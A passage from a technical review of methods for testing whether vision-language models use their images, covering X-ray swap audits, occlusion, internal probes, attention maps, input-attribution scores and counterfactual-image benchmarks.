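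Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, tested eleven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on NaturalBench. The models' single-item scores ranged from 64% to 80%. Newer models did not always do better. InternVL3.5-8B scored 71.4%, below InternVL3-8B's 79.8%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%, below its predecessor's 78.7%. These models are small, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so none of these scores indicates how well current frontier models would do.

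### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Benchmark makers have to build balanced pairs specially, but anyone with labelled images can do something similar. In June 2026, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this with chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked 2,548 yes/no questions. Of these, 1,852 took the form "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?", and the other 696 asked whether a sentence from a radiology report described the X-ray accurately.

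They tested eight systems. Five were VLMs, two of them specialised for medicine. Two were text-only controls, which received the questions but no X-rays. The last was a vision-only classifier, which received the X-rays and had a separate yes/no output for each finding.

For each question about a finding, the researchers replaced the X-ray twice. The same-label swap used another patient's X-ray with the same correct answer, and the opposite-label swap used one with the opposite answer. They then looked at the questions that the system had originally answered correctly and calculated three measures:

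- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the share of those answers that stayed the same after the same-label swap.
- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the share that changed after the opposite-label swap.
- The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) is the difference between the two rates of change, OFR − (100% − UAR).

A model that read every X-ray correctly would have a UAR and an OFR of 100%, and so a premium of 100 points. The same-label swap is needed because answers can change for reasons unrelated to the finding. A model that answered by coin toss would change half its answers after an opposite-label swap, giving it an OFR of 50%, but it would also change half after a same-label swap, so its premium would be zero. A model that always gave the same answer would also have a premium of zero.

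Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers after the opposite-label swap. Its UAR was 86.4%, so it also changed 13.6% after the same-label swap. Its premium is

15.0 − 13.6 = 1.4 points,

with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 3.9. The X-ray affected some of its answers, but they changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it was reversed.

Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% after the opposite-label swap and 22.3% after the same-label swap, a difference of 31.3 points. (The published premium is 30.9, because it covers only the questions that Gemma answered under both swaps.)

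Before running the opposite-label swap, Lotfinia and colleagues set a rule for classifying the systems. A system uses the image if the 95% interval for its premium lies above zero. It ignores the image if its OFR is 0% and its UAR is 100%, each measured over at least 100 answers. Any other system is "unstable", which means its answers change without following the correct label.

| System | Accuracy on all questions (%) | UAR (%) | OFR (%) | SSP (points) | Category |
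|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only classifier | 72.2 (findings only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
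| MedGemma-27B-text (control) | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (control) | 40.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |

The controls were bound to get the scores they did on the swaps, but LLaVA-Med-7B received every X-ray and answered "yes" each time. Each of the eight systems fell into the same category again on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital.

The bar for "uses image" is low, since the four systems that met it still kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. Their use of the image also depended heavily on the finding. They changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of the four changed only 2% to 6% of those about atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). The overall category would therefore give little reassurance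 to a hospital interested in atelectasis.

### How a model with no X-rays scored 92%

Without images, MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% on the pooled questions, more than two of the VLMs. On one 452-question part of the test, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B on the questions that both answered.

Every X-ray in that part showed the finding in question, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. MedGemma-27B-text said "yes" to 92.6% of all the questions about findings. In another part, where "no" was correct slightly more often than "yes", it scored 46.4%.

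Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It averages the share of "yes" cases that a model gets right and the share of "no" cases that it gets right. A model that answers "yes" 92% of the time, whatever the X-ray shows, gets about 92% of the "yes" cases and 8% of the "no" cases right, for an average of 50%. MedGemma-27B-text had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% on the questions about findings.

To compare the systems fairly, the researchers used the 1,976 questions that needed the X-ray and contained both "yes" and "no" cases. Balanced accuracy was 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B, 61.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 57.4% for MedGemma-1.5-4B and 53.0% for the text-only MedGemma. On the questions that both answered, Gemma scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only control.

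That lead came from the questions about findings. On the questions about report sentences, neither Gemma nor Qwen had a significantly higher balanced accuracy than the control, so the swap results don't carry over to that task. (The researchers could not run an opposite-label swap there, because a sentence has no opposite label.)

The pooled score also leaves out refusals. The control sensibly declined 251 of the report-sentence questions and asked for the image. Counting every non-answer as wrong lowers its score from 55.3% to 49.8%, which is still slightly above LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4.

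### What removal and occlusion added

When noise or a photograph of a cat replaced the X-rays, the three VLMs that used images said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Gemma often declined to answer, and its usual reply when shown the cat was "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Accuracy in these conditions equalled the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. It therefore depended on the model's default answer and the mix of questions, and did not measure how the model used a real X-ray.

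The same thing happens outside medicine. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), researchers tested a model on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether objects are present in an image. When they replaced the model's image vectors with an average over many images, it answered "yes" to only 0.6% of the questions. When they used zeros instead, it answered "yes" to every question. Of the replacements they compared, only vectors from another real image led the model to give both answers often.

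A swap shows that something in the X-ray affected the answer, but not what. So in the 452 cases where a radiologist had marked the finding with a box, the researchers covered the box with a black rectangle. As a control, they covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers changed by covering the marked area (%) | Correct answers changed by covering the other area (%) |
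|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Vision-only classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Covering the marked area had the larger effect in every case, though the difference for Qwen was small. The vision-only classifier had the highest swap premium and the smallest response to the rectangle. It receives only the image, so it must have used evidence outside the covered area. A small response to occlusion is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using the image.

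The boxes were also imperfect. When two radiologists checked 120 of them, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

Confidence did not help identify the answers that depended on the marked area. Qwen gave an average probability of 82% to the correct answers that changed when the researchers covered that area, and 94% to those that didn't. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern.

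### How the radiologists did

Two radiologists read 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, and answered the same questions as the systems. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists had some advantage because they saw the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224.

These scores give a rough human benchmark for the swap premium. The premium equals twice the balanced accuracy on the replacement X-rays, minus 100, so scores of 86% and 82% correspond to premiums of about 72 and 64 points. A score of 73% corresponds to 46 points.

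The radiologists also read some of the X-rays with the marked area covered. One changed 38.4% of the correct answers and the other 13.3%, and the rates for the VLMs that used the image fell within this range. The radiologists had instructions to judge from the rest of the X-ray if necessary, and they evidently differed in how much they could infer from it.

On a second set of 80 X-rays, three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. The text-only control scored 83.8% and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100%. The set contained many difficult cases, but every X-ray showed the finding, so a model could beat all three radiologists by always answering "yes". A comparison with human experts should also include X-rays without the finding.

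### Choosing the replacement images

The audit matched its replacement X-rays only on the label of the finding in question, so the new patient could have other diseases, a pacemaker or a different type of X-ray. For instance, front-to-back chest X-rays mostly come from portable machines used for sicker patients. If pneumonia is more common among those patients, a model could recognise the type of X-ray and answer "yes" without detecting the pneumonia.

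When the researchers kept only the 680 questions whose three X-rays were all of the same type, the premiums of the systems that used the image fell from 22.7–41.8 points to 16.1–33.5. Every system stayed in its category. Part of the original premium may therefore have come from the type of X-ray or things associated with it, but most of it remained.

Images can be matched more closely when the records allow it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, paired microscope slides of tumours from different patients whose reports gave opposite findings. The slides in each pair showed the same type of cancer and came from the same tissue source, because sources differ in how they stain and scan slides.

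They also measured whether answers changed in the right direction. They took the pairs for which a model gave two different answers, one of them correct for the first slide. *Directional accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which the model gave that answer for the first slide rather than the second. Chance is 50%, so a model that reacts only to differences in staining should score about that. But a model that changed its answer for only 2 pairs in 100, correctly both times, would score 100%, so directional accuracy needs to appear beside a measure of how much the model's answers change. Zhang and colleagues report such a measure.

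Matching doesn't correct for wrong labels. If a share e of the replacement labels is wrong under each swap, a perfect reader appears to fail on that share both times, and its premium falls to 100% − 2e. With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect reader could expect a premium of at most 80 points. Software extracted the X-ray labels from the radiologists' reports, and for some findings the researchers had to count "uncertain" as absent. Removing the 78 original cases where this happened changed the main measures by at most 2.8 points. Tumour slides have a further problem, because a report describes the whole specimen but the slide shows only one section of it, so the finding may not be on the slide.

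The three swap measures leave out questions the model first got wrong, because a changed answer means something different for them. Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia and wrongly says "no". After an opposite-label swap, "no" is correct, so a model that reads the new X-ray properly would keep its answer. Counting changes over all questions would mix these cases with those where the answer should change.

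Scoring the answers to the swapped X-rays is no safer. After the opposite-label swap, Mistral-Small-4 scored 59.6%, almost the same as the 59.9% scored by the weakest of the systems that used the image. The finding was present in 1,102 of the 1,852 original cases and absent from those same cases after the swap, so always answering "no" would then have scored 59.5%. Mistral-Small-4 had answered "no" to more than 90% of the original questions.

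Each version of the question should also go to the model in a fresh conversation. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the image after a model had begun to reason about the first one, then let the model process the new image in full. Keeping more of the earlier reasoning made models less accurate about the new image, and accuracy fell most steeply in models trained to reason at length. In that setting, an unchanged answer may come from the model's earlier text rather than the question.

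Even well-matched images of two patients differ in many ways besides the finding. Editing one object in an image gives a closer comparison, though the edit can leave traces that affect a model's answer.

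## Hiding the relevant part of the image and looking inside the model

Hiding part of an image can show whether that part affected the answer, which an image swap can't do. To test whether a model used the banana to report the banana's colour, a tester can hide the banana and leave the rest of the kitchen in view. The tester then compares the model's answers and their probabilities, because the probability of "yellow" may fall even if the answer stays the same. With an open model, the tester can also look for the visual evidence in the internal vectors.

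If the answer doesn't change when the banana is hidden, the model may have ignored the banana, or it may have inferred the answer from the fruit bowl. Most of the work in these tests goes into telling these two cases apart.

### Covering or replacing an object

Lan and colleagues automated this kind of test on POPE, the benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture. GPT-5 picked out the object named in the question, a detection program drew a box around it, and a segmentation program traced its outline. The researchers then blacked out either the area inside the outline or the whole box. In a third version, Gemini 3 replaced the object with a different one. All the original photographs contained the object, so a model that saw it would answer "yes" before the edit.

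| Model | "Yes" to the original (%) | "Yes" with the outline blacked out (%) | "Yes" with the box blacked out (%) | "Yes" with a different object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | not tested |

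Blacking out only the area inside an object's outline leaves a silhouette, and a giraffe is still recognisable from its silhouette. Blacking out the whole box removes that clue, and doing so lowered the figure further for every model. But a black rectangle doesn't show that the object is absent. Anyone who sees one beside a plate and a knife might reasonably guess that it hides a fork.

A different object is evidence against the original one, so the correct answer becomes "no". Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" to 84% of the pictures with a black box but to only 34% of those with a different object. Many of its answers about the covered pictures were therefore probably guesses from the scene, which it dropped when it could see something else there. The "yes" answers that remained are better evidence of neglect, since people had checked the edited pictures. But there were only 117 of these pictures,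 and LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B improved by less than ten points.

The surroundings are also more informative on some benchmarks than on others. On MME, a broader test of perception, blacking out the box lowered the share of "yes" answers to between 20% and 45%.

The probabilities changed more than the answers did. Lan and colleagues measured the model's preference for "yes" as a decision margin,

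Δ = ln p(yes) − ln p(no).

In their supplementary results, the average margin for the 149 original photographs is 4.56, which corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes". Blacking out the outline reduced the odds to about 9 to 1, and blacking out the box reduced them to about 3 to 1. Blacking out the box lowered the margin for 88% of the photographs, so the object's own pixels had contributed to most of the answers, including many that stayed the same without them.

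### Dropping most of the patches

Lan and colleagues began their study after a stranger result. They randomly deleted some of the image encoder's output patch vectors and gave the language model the rest. With 75% of the vectors deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 points on POPE. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with 25% deleted than with none deleted.

This does not mean that the models can do without three quarters of the picture. The researchers point out that the encoder mixes information between patches before the deletion, so the remaining vectors may describe areas whose own vectors are gone. A random quarter of the patches will also usually include some from any large object. Lan and colleagues found that vectors from different parts of the picture became increasingly alike in the encoder's deeper layers. They interpret this as a loss of fine spatial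 detail, but it would also explain why so many vectors are dispensable.

Hiding the same share of the picture before it reached the encoder lowered scores much more. When the researchers blacked out the top half and the lower left quarter, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B each lost 18 points.

Even that figure understates the effect, because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are not in the photograph, and blacking out part of it doesn't change the correct answers to those questions. In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", blacking out part of the photograph reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 97% to 77%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 58% for objects in the photograph, but only from 99% to 96% for absent objects.

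The near-chance scores without an image came from showing the models a completely black picture, and most of them always answered "no". That is correct for a black picture, but the answer key still referred to the original photographs. The result shows that these models don't say "yes" to POPE questions on the wording alone. When they say "yes" when asked about a covered object, something else in the picture must have contributed, possibly by making the object seem likely.

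### The Visual Sensitivity Index

Neither a changed answer nor a fall in accuracy shows how far the probabilities moved on a single question. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, proposed a measure for this, the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI). A program finds the object that the question mentions and blurs it. The index then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the blur:

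VSI = Σ p(token | original) × ln [p(token | original) / p(token | blurred)].

The index is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each token's old and new probabilities, then averages these logarithms, giving more weight to tokens that were likely before the blur. If nothing changes, every ratio is 1, so the index is zero.

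Zhang counts a question as insensitive if its index is below 0.05. Suppose the only options are "yes" and "no". If the model's probability for "yes" falls from 90% to 80%, the index is 0.037, so the question counts as insensitive despite a noticeable loss of confidence. A fall from 55% to 45% gives an index of 0.020, so the question also counts as insensitive, although the model's answer has changed.

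Zhang tested six open models on POPE, MMVP (pairs of similar-looking pictures) and HallusionBench (which includes many charts and diagrams). With only the relevant region blurred, between 40% and 97% of the questions were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. A comparison using one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the same 200 questions found that 41.5% were insensitive when only that region was blurred and about 6% when the whole image was.

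The models clearly respond to their images, but they often barely respond to the region that the program blurred. They should have responded only if that region held the evidence. On POPE, the program found a region for more than 97% of the questions. If Zhang's sample had the benchmark's usual balance, about half of the questions named an object that was not in the image, so the program must often have boxed something else. For example, if the program mistook a fork for a spoon and blurred it, a model that had answered that there was no spoon would have no reason to change its answer.

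Charts cause a similar problem, because the answer may depend on an axis label far from the blurred area. HallusionBench usually had the highest share of insensitive questions, and Zhang attributes this partly to its figures and diagrams.

Results from hiding parts of an image can depend on the program that divides it into segments. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) hid different combinations of segments in photographs to estimate which ones mattered to the answer. They then measured how well those segments overlapped with the region that people had marked as relevant, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). For the same model and 50 photographs, the average was 0.35 with one segmentation program and 0.45 with another. They conclude that they can't yet attribute the low overlap to the model.

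The six models also tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same questions. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.40, and it was well above zero even for models with different encoders and language models. Zhang suggests that their shared style of pretraining causes this. Features of the questions would also produce this agreement, for example if the blurred object was tiny or the scene made its presence obvious.

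### What the encoder registered

If the image encoder lost the blurred detail, the language model could hardly have used it. To check whether the detail was lost, Zhang trained a probe for each model to tell blurred pictures from originals using only the encoder's output. On 83 pictures for which Qwen3-VL-8B had an index below 0.05, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, but blurring changed the models' top answers for only 2% to 11% of the pictures.

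Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points between the encoder and the language model. This overstates the difference, because a probe guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. If the encoder captured nothing and the answers never changed, the gap would still be about 50 points. The probes exceeded chance by 22 to 29 points, which is a more useful figure.

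So the encoders registered the blur in many of these pictures. Zhang concludes that the information is present but does not reach the output. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the encoder captures the evidence and the language model then fails to use it.

The probes detect blur, not whether the picture contains a spoon, and answering a question about spoons doesn't require reporting that part of the photograph is out of focus. The probes also did better, at 86% to 91%, on a comparison set of pictures where the models were sensitive. The blur may have removed less from the insensitive pictures, for instance because the objects were smaller.

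An unchanged answer can also be right. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong about 10.5% of the fifth of questions to which it was least sensitive, so it was right about nearly 90% of them. It made no mistakes at all on the most sensitive fifth, which does suggest that low sensitivity carries some risk. On MMVP, the pattern reversed, with errors on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive. (These rates leave out the questions for which the model produced no usable answer, which on POPE was 28% of them.)

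Confident wrong answers that the blur does not affect are the most likely cases of a model neglecting the image. Among the fifth of answers least sensitive to the blur, they made up 5% to 15% on POPE and typically 25% to 30% on HallusionBench. All three models that Zhang compared gave this kind of answer on only 11 questions across the three benchmarks. The index usually predicted errors no better than the model's own confidence did. Confidence was the best predictor in 10 of 18 model-benchmark pairs, the index alone was best in one, and mixtures that included the index were best in the other seven.

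### Starting from the questions models get wrong

A stronger case for neglect starts with tasks that the encoder can solve but the full model can't. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared open VLMs with a direct readout of their own encoders on six such tasks, including judging depth. Another task is to pick which of four points corresponds to a different point marked in a picture. A readout can do this without a language model, by comparing the encoder's vectors for those points. The VLMs did far worse than the readouts, often near chance, and their answers resembled those of models that weren't given the pictures.

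*Hidden in plain sight* tested three explanations and places the bottleneck in the language model's use of visual information. Probes did about as well at every layer of the language model as on the encoder, which suggests that the language model had not destroyed the visual information. Poor prompts were not the main cause either, since adding prompt vectors tuned for the task helped only a little. The researchers then trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. Training the language model helped most, and it also reduced the preference for particular answer letters.

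This is better evidence than an answer that stays the same when the image is blurred, because the models answered wrongly even though the encoders had captured the information they needed. Still, training can teach a model a new skill as well as get it to use one it already had. The original language models may have had the right vectors but never learned how to compare them, which is a different fault from overlooking evidence in favour of a language prior.

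The amount of information lost on the way to the answer also varies a great deal between models. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) measured object recognition on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, by training probes at three stages and comparing their results with the written answers.

| Model | Probe on encoder (%) | Probe on connector (%) | Probe on vectors for the response (%) | Written answer (%) |
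|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 90.2 |

All three encoders identified nearly everything. In BLIP-2, the information was much harder to recover after the language model had processed it. InstructBLIP retained it until the response but often failed to express it, and LLaVA-1.5 lost little at any stage. The same study found that encoders were poor at capturing how objects were arranged, so they cause some of the errors on spatial questions.

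Probing different layers can give conflicting results about where the loss occurs. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that, on tasks that involve tracing the outlines of objects, visual information built up over the first two thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. *Hidden in plain sight* found no such decline on its own tasks. A lower probe score at a late layer may only mean that the information has changed form, and *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns against adding up such differences as if they measured information lost. It also recommends comparing every probe with a control task, in which researchers usually train an identical probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn without help from the model.

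Veikherman and colleagues, whose probe found unused evidence behind most of two models' errors, also tested the probe by adding increasing noise to the object in question. The share of LLaVA-1.6-7B's original errors in which the probe found evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, and the model's error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. The probe therefore responded to the visible object, not just to the kind of scene. In these models the image comes before the question, so the question could not have influenced the image vectors the probe examined.

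The noise also gave them a lower bound on neglect. The probe found no evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, and their published bound implies that this figure rose to about 69% with moderate noise on the object. Suppose the probe is at least as likely to find no evidence when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. Then the evidence was missing in at most 0.156 / 0.69, or about 22.5%, of the errors, and was present but unused in at least 77.5%.

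The case that a model neglects visual evidence is most convincing when helping it use that evidence changes its answer. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in the deeper layers to find the image regions that held the evidence, then selectively masked the image to highlight them. This improved accuracy without any training in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. But language models don't always neglect the visual information they receive. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked the usual exchange of information between image vectors in three VLMs and found that the language model could largely compensate.

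### Why a map of attention is not enough

Many papers use an attention map to show which parts of an image a model attended to. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For every token the model generates, each head assigns a weight to each earlier token and image patch, and these weights determine how the head combines their vectors. A map with high weights on the banana looks like good evidence that the model used the banana.

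Attention can mislead because it also depends on things unrelated to the picture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, examined methods for detecting when a caption mentions objects that are not in the image. One method adds up the attention from a word to the image, on the theory that this attention is lower when the object isn't there. Another adds up the attention to the earlier words of the caption.

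Models invent more objects towards the end of a caption, so the researchers tried a detector that used only a word's position in the caption. Given one invented object and one real one, it ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 81% for each of the two attention methods. The researchers then moved words towards the start of the caption by deleting the sentences before them. The scores from the attention methods fell, and the change in position accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall, which means the methods had mostly been measuring word position.

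High attention to the right region may also have no effect on the answer, for example if later layers discard what the attention head retrieved. Low attention to an input doesn't prove that the model ignored it either. This limitation also weakened the evidence from attention measurements in the study of models that first saw images late in training.

Attention is more informative when researchers use it to choose which heads to disable. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, ranked heads by how strongly they attended to an object while the model wrote the coordinates of a box around it. Switching off the top 20 heads, about 2% of the total, lowered box accuracy by as much as 80 points. Switching off 20 random heads had very little effect. The models still wrote boxes in the correct format, but in the wrong places. The same heads also mattered for questions about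 attributes and counting. Switching off heads that earlier studies selected by other criteria, including how concentrated their attention was, had less effect.

### Two toy cases

Even a perfect way of hiding an input has limits. Suppose the text and the image each contain one symbol, 0 or 1, and both values are equally common.

In the first case, the two symbols always match and the answer is their shared value. A model that can read either symbol will still answer correctly if a tester hides only the image or only the text. Each test on its own suggests that the hidden input was unnecessary, although the model may normally use both.

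In the second case, the answer is the exclusive-or of the symbols, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the text symbol is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the image. The two inputs together determine the answer, but neither helps alone. Hiding either one leaves the model guessing, so adding the two losses would count the same information twice.

Information theory has names for these situations. *Redundant* information is available from either input, as in the first case. *Unique* information is available from only one of them, and *synergistic* information only from the combination, as in the exclusive-or. If I again stands for the reduction in uncertainty about the answer, then

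I(answer; text, image) = redundant + unique to text + unique to image + synergistic,

I(answer; text) = redundant + unique to text,

I(answer; image) = redundant + unique to image.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the redundant information and leaves the unique information in the image plus the synergistic information, which is roughly what a no-image test measures. The three equations contain four unknowns, so they can't determine the parts without a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several.

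Visual question answering is mostly synergistic, since an image alone predicts little about the answer. But the image itself contains a lot of redundancy. A bunch of bananas shows the same colour several times, so a model's answer may not change when a tester covers one banana. Redundancy is also a likely reason why covering a finding had little effect on the vision-only classifier in the chest X-ray audit, even though the classifier depended on its images.

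### Scores for each input's contribution

Researchers have proposed several scores that summarise how a trained model uses its inputs. One of these, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), tests for synergy. Hessel and Lee (2020) designed it in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* to remove what a model gains by combining text and image and keep what each contributes separately.

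It works on models that give a score to every possible answer. The tester runs the model on every pairing of a text with an image in the test set, including all the mismatched ones. For text tᵢ and image vᵢ, the new score is

EMAP(tᵢ, vᵢ) = average of f(tᵢ, any image) + average of f(any text, vᵢ) − average of f over all pairs,

where f is the model's original score. The first average is what the text contributes regardless of the image, and the second is what the image contributes regardless of the text. In the exclusive-or case, all these averages are the same for both answers, so the model can only guess. Hessel and Lee confirmed this on an artificial task that required combining two inputs, where a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%.

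On the balanced second version of the VQA dataset, EMAP lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, an early VLM, from 70.3% to 40.5%. Text-only networks score about 44% on that dataset, so the images seem to have helped almost entirely in combination with the questions. But on seven tasks that involved classifying or ranking social-media posts, EMAP often made little or no difference, even for models that could combine their inputs.

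If EMAP leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, the model gained nothing from combining its inputs, but it may have used both separately or only one. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 500 test items require 250,000 runs, and it doesn't apply directly to models that write free-form answers.

The *perceptual score* measures reliance on a single input. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffle that input among the test items, so that each question arrives with a random item's picture, and measure the lost accuracy:

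perceptual score = (accuracy − accuracy after shuffling) / Z.

They suggest two choices for Z. One is the model's own accuracy, which gives the same ratio as Visual Dependence but with the wrong images instead of none. The other is the gap between 100% and the accuracy from always giving the most common answer, which makes tasks of different difficulty easier to compare. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% after shuffling, and a constant answer would have been right 40% of the time, the score is 0.375 with the first choice and 0.5 with the second. Gat and colleagues applied the score to models of the time and found that the newer and more accurate ones tended to rely less on the images.

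Some of the shuffled pictures will have the same correct answer as the original, and others will not. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that these two groups can shift the score in opposite directions, so that their effects cancel out. The X-ray audit avoided this by reporting same-label and opposite-label swaps separately. A random picture may also contain no banana, so a question about the banana's colour would have no correct answer.

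*MM-SHAP* (2022) divides credit for a model's answer between the text and the image, whether or not the answer is right. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, which here are the words and image patches. The method hides many combinations of words and patches and calculates how much revealing each word or patch changes the model's output on average. It then adds up the sizes of these effects for the words and for the patches and expresses each total as a percentage of the whole. ALBEF, an early VLM, had an average text share of 62.4% in a version trained to answer questions about images and 56.0% in one trained to locate objects from descriptions.

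Researchers can calculate the shares even for a model that fails the task, because the calculation doesn't use accuracy. For the same reason, a high image share doesn't mean that the model read the image correctly.

The toy cases in the table show what each score can detect. One model adds up the evidence from both inputs and guesses if they disagree, another reads only the text, and the third computes the exclusive-or of the two inputs. Each model has perfect accuracy on its own task and guesses when it lacks the information it needs.

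| Measure | Matching inputs, model uses both | Matching inputs, model reads only the text | Exclusive-or, model uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the image hidden (%) | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Accuracy with the text hidden (%) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy after EMAP (%) | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling the images (points) | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Image share under MM-SHAP (%) | 50 | 0 | 50 |

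MM-SHAP gives the same result for redundancy as for synergy. EMAP and the no-image test separate those two cases, but they can't distinguish a model that uses both matching inputs from one that ignores the image. Shuffling the images can, because half of the shuffled images contradict the text.

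## Testing with images that contradict expectation or accompanying text

Two models may both say that a dog in an ordinary picture has four legs, one by counting them and the other by recalling how many legs dogs have. If the picture shows a dog with five legs, the first model will answer five and the second will still answer four. Researchers call such a picture a counterfactual image, and a test question about it is a conflict item.

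The picture can also conflict with another part of the input, such as a caption, a web page or a soundtrack. These conflicts need a different interpretation because a caption is evidence about this particular picture and may well be correct, whereas a model's memory supplies an expectation about dogs in general.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side and add one leg to each. They kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clear. They also changed single elements of logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, altered some optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier benchmarks often put a false statement in the question, which could by itself have caused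 the wrong answer.

Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17% on the altered pictures and only 2% on the altered animals. About 76% of their answers matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or, for the grids, from the surrounding cells.

The perfect score on the unaltered pictures confirms that the models recognised the subjects and knew the usual facts, but it doesn't show that they can count, because a model that can't count legs would also score 100% by remembering. The edits are also so small that a counting error can look like recall. If a model tries to count five legs and misses one, it answers four, the same answer it would give from memory. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures were also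 hard to read.

Removing the backgrounds raised the models' average accuracy to 38% and cut the share of predicted answers to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the backgrounds prompt the models to give the familiar answer. That is plausible, but they also cropped the animal pictures, which may have made the legs easier to see.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) controlled for more of this in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as ears or wheels. Most counts are small, and many edits change the count by more than one. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, so one person alone would probably score lower.

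The models chose the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%. Each question had three wrong options, but the usual count made up 77% of the errors. The result was similar when the questions had no options. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference, so the expectation must have come mainly from recognising the subject in the picture.

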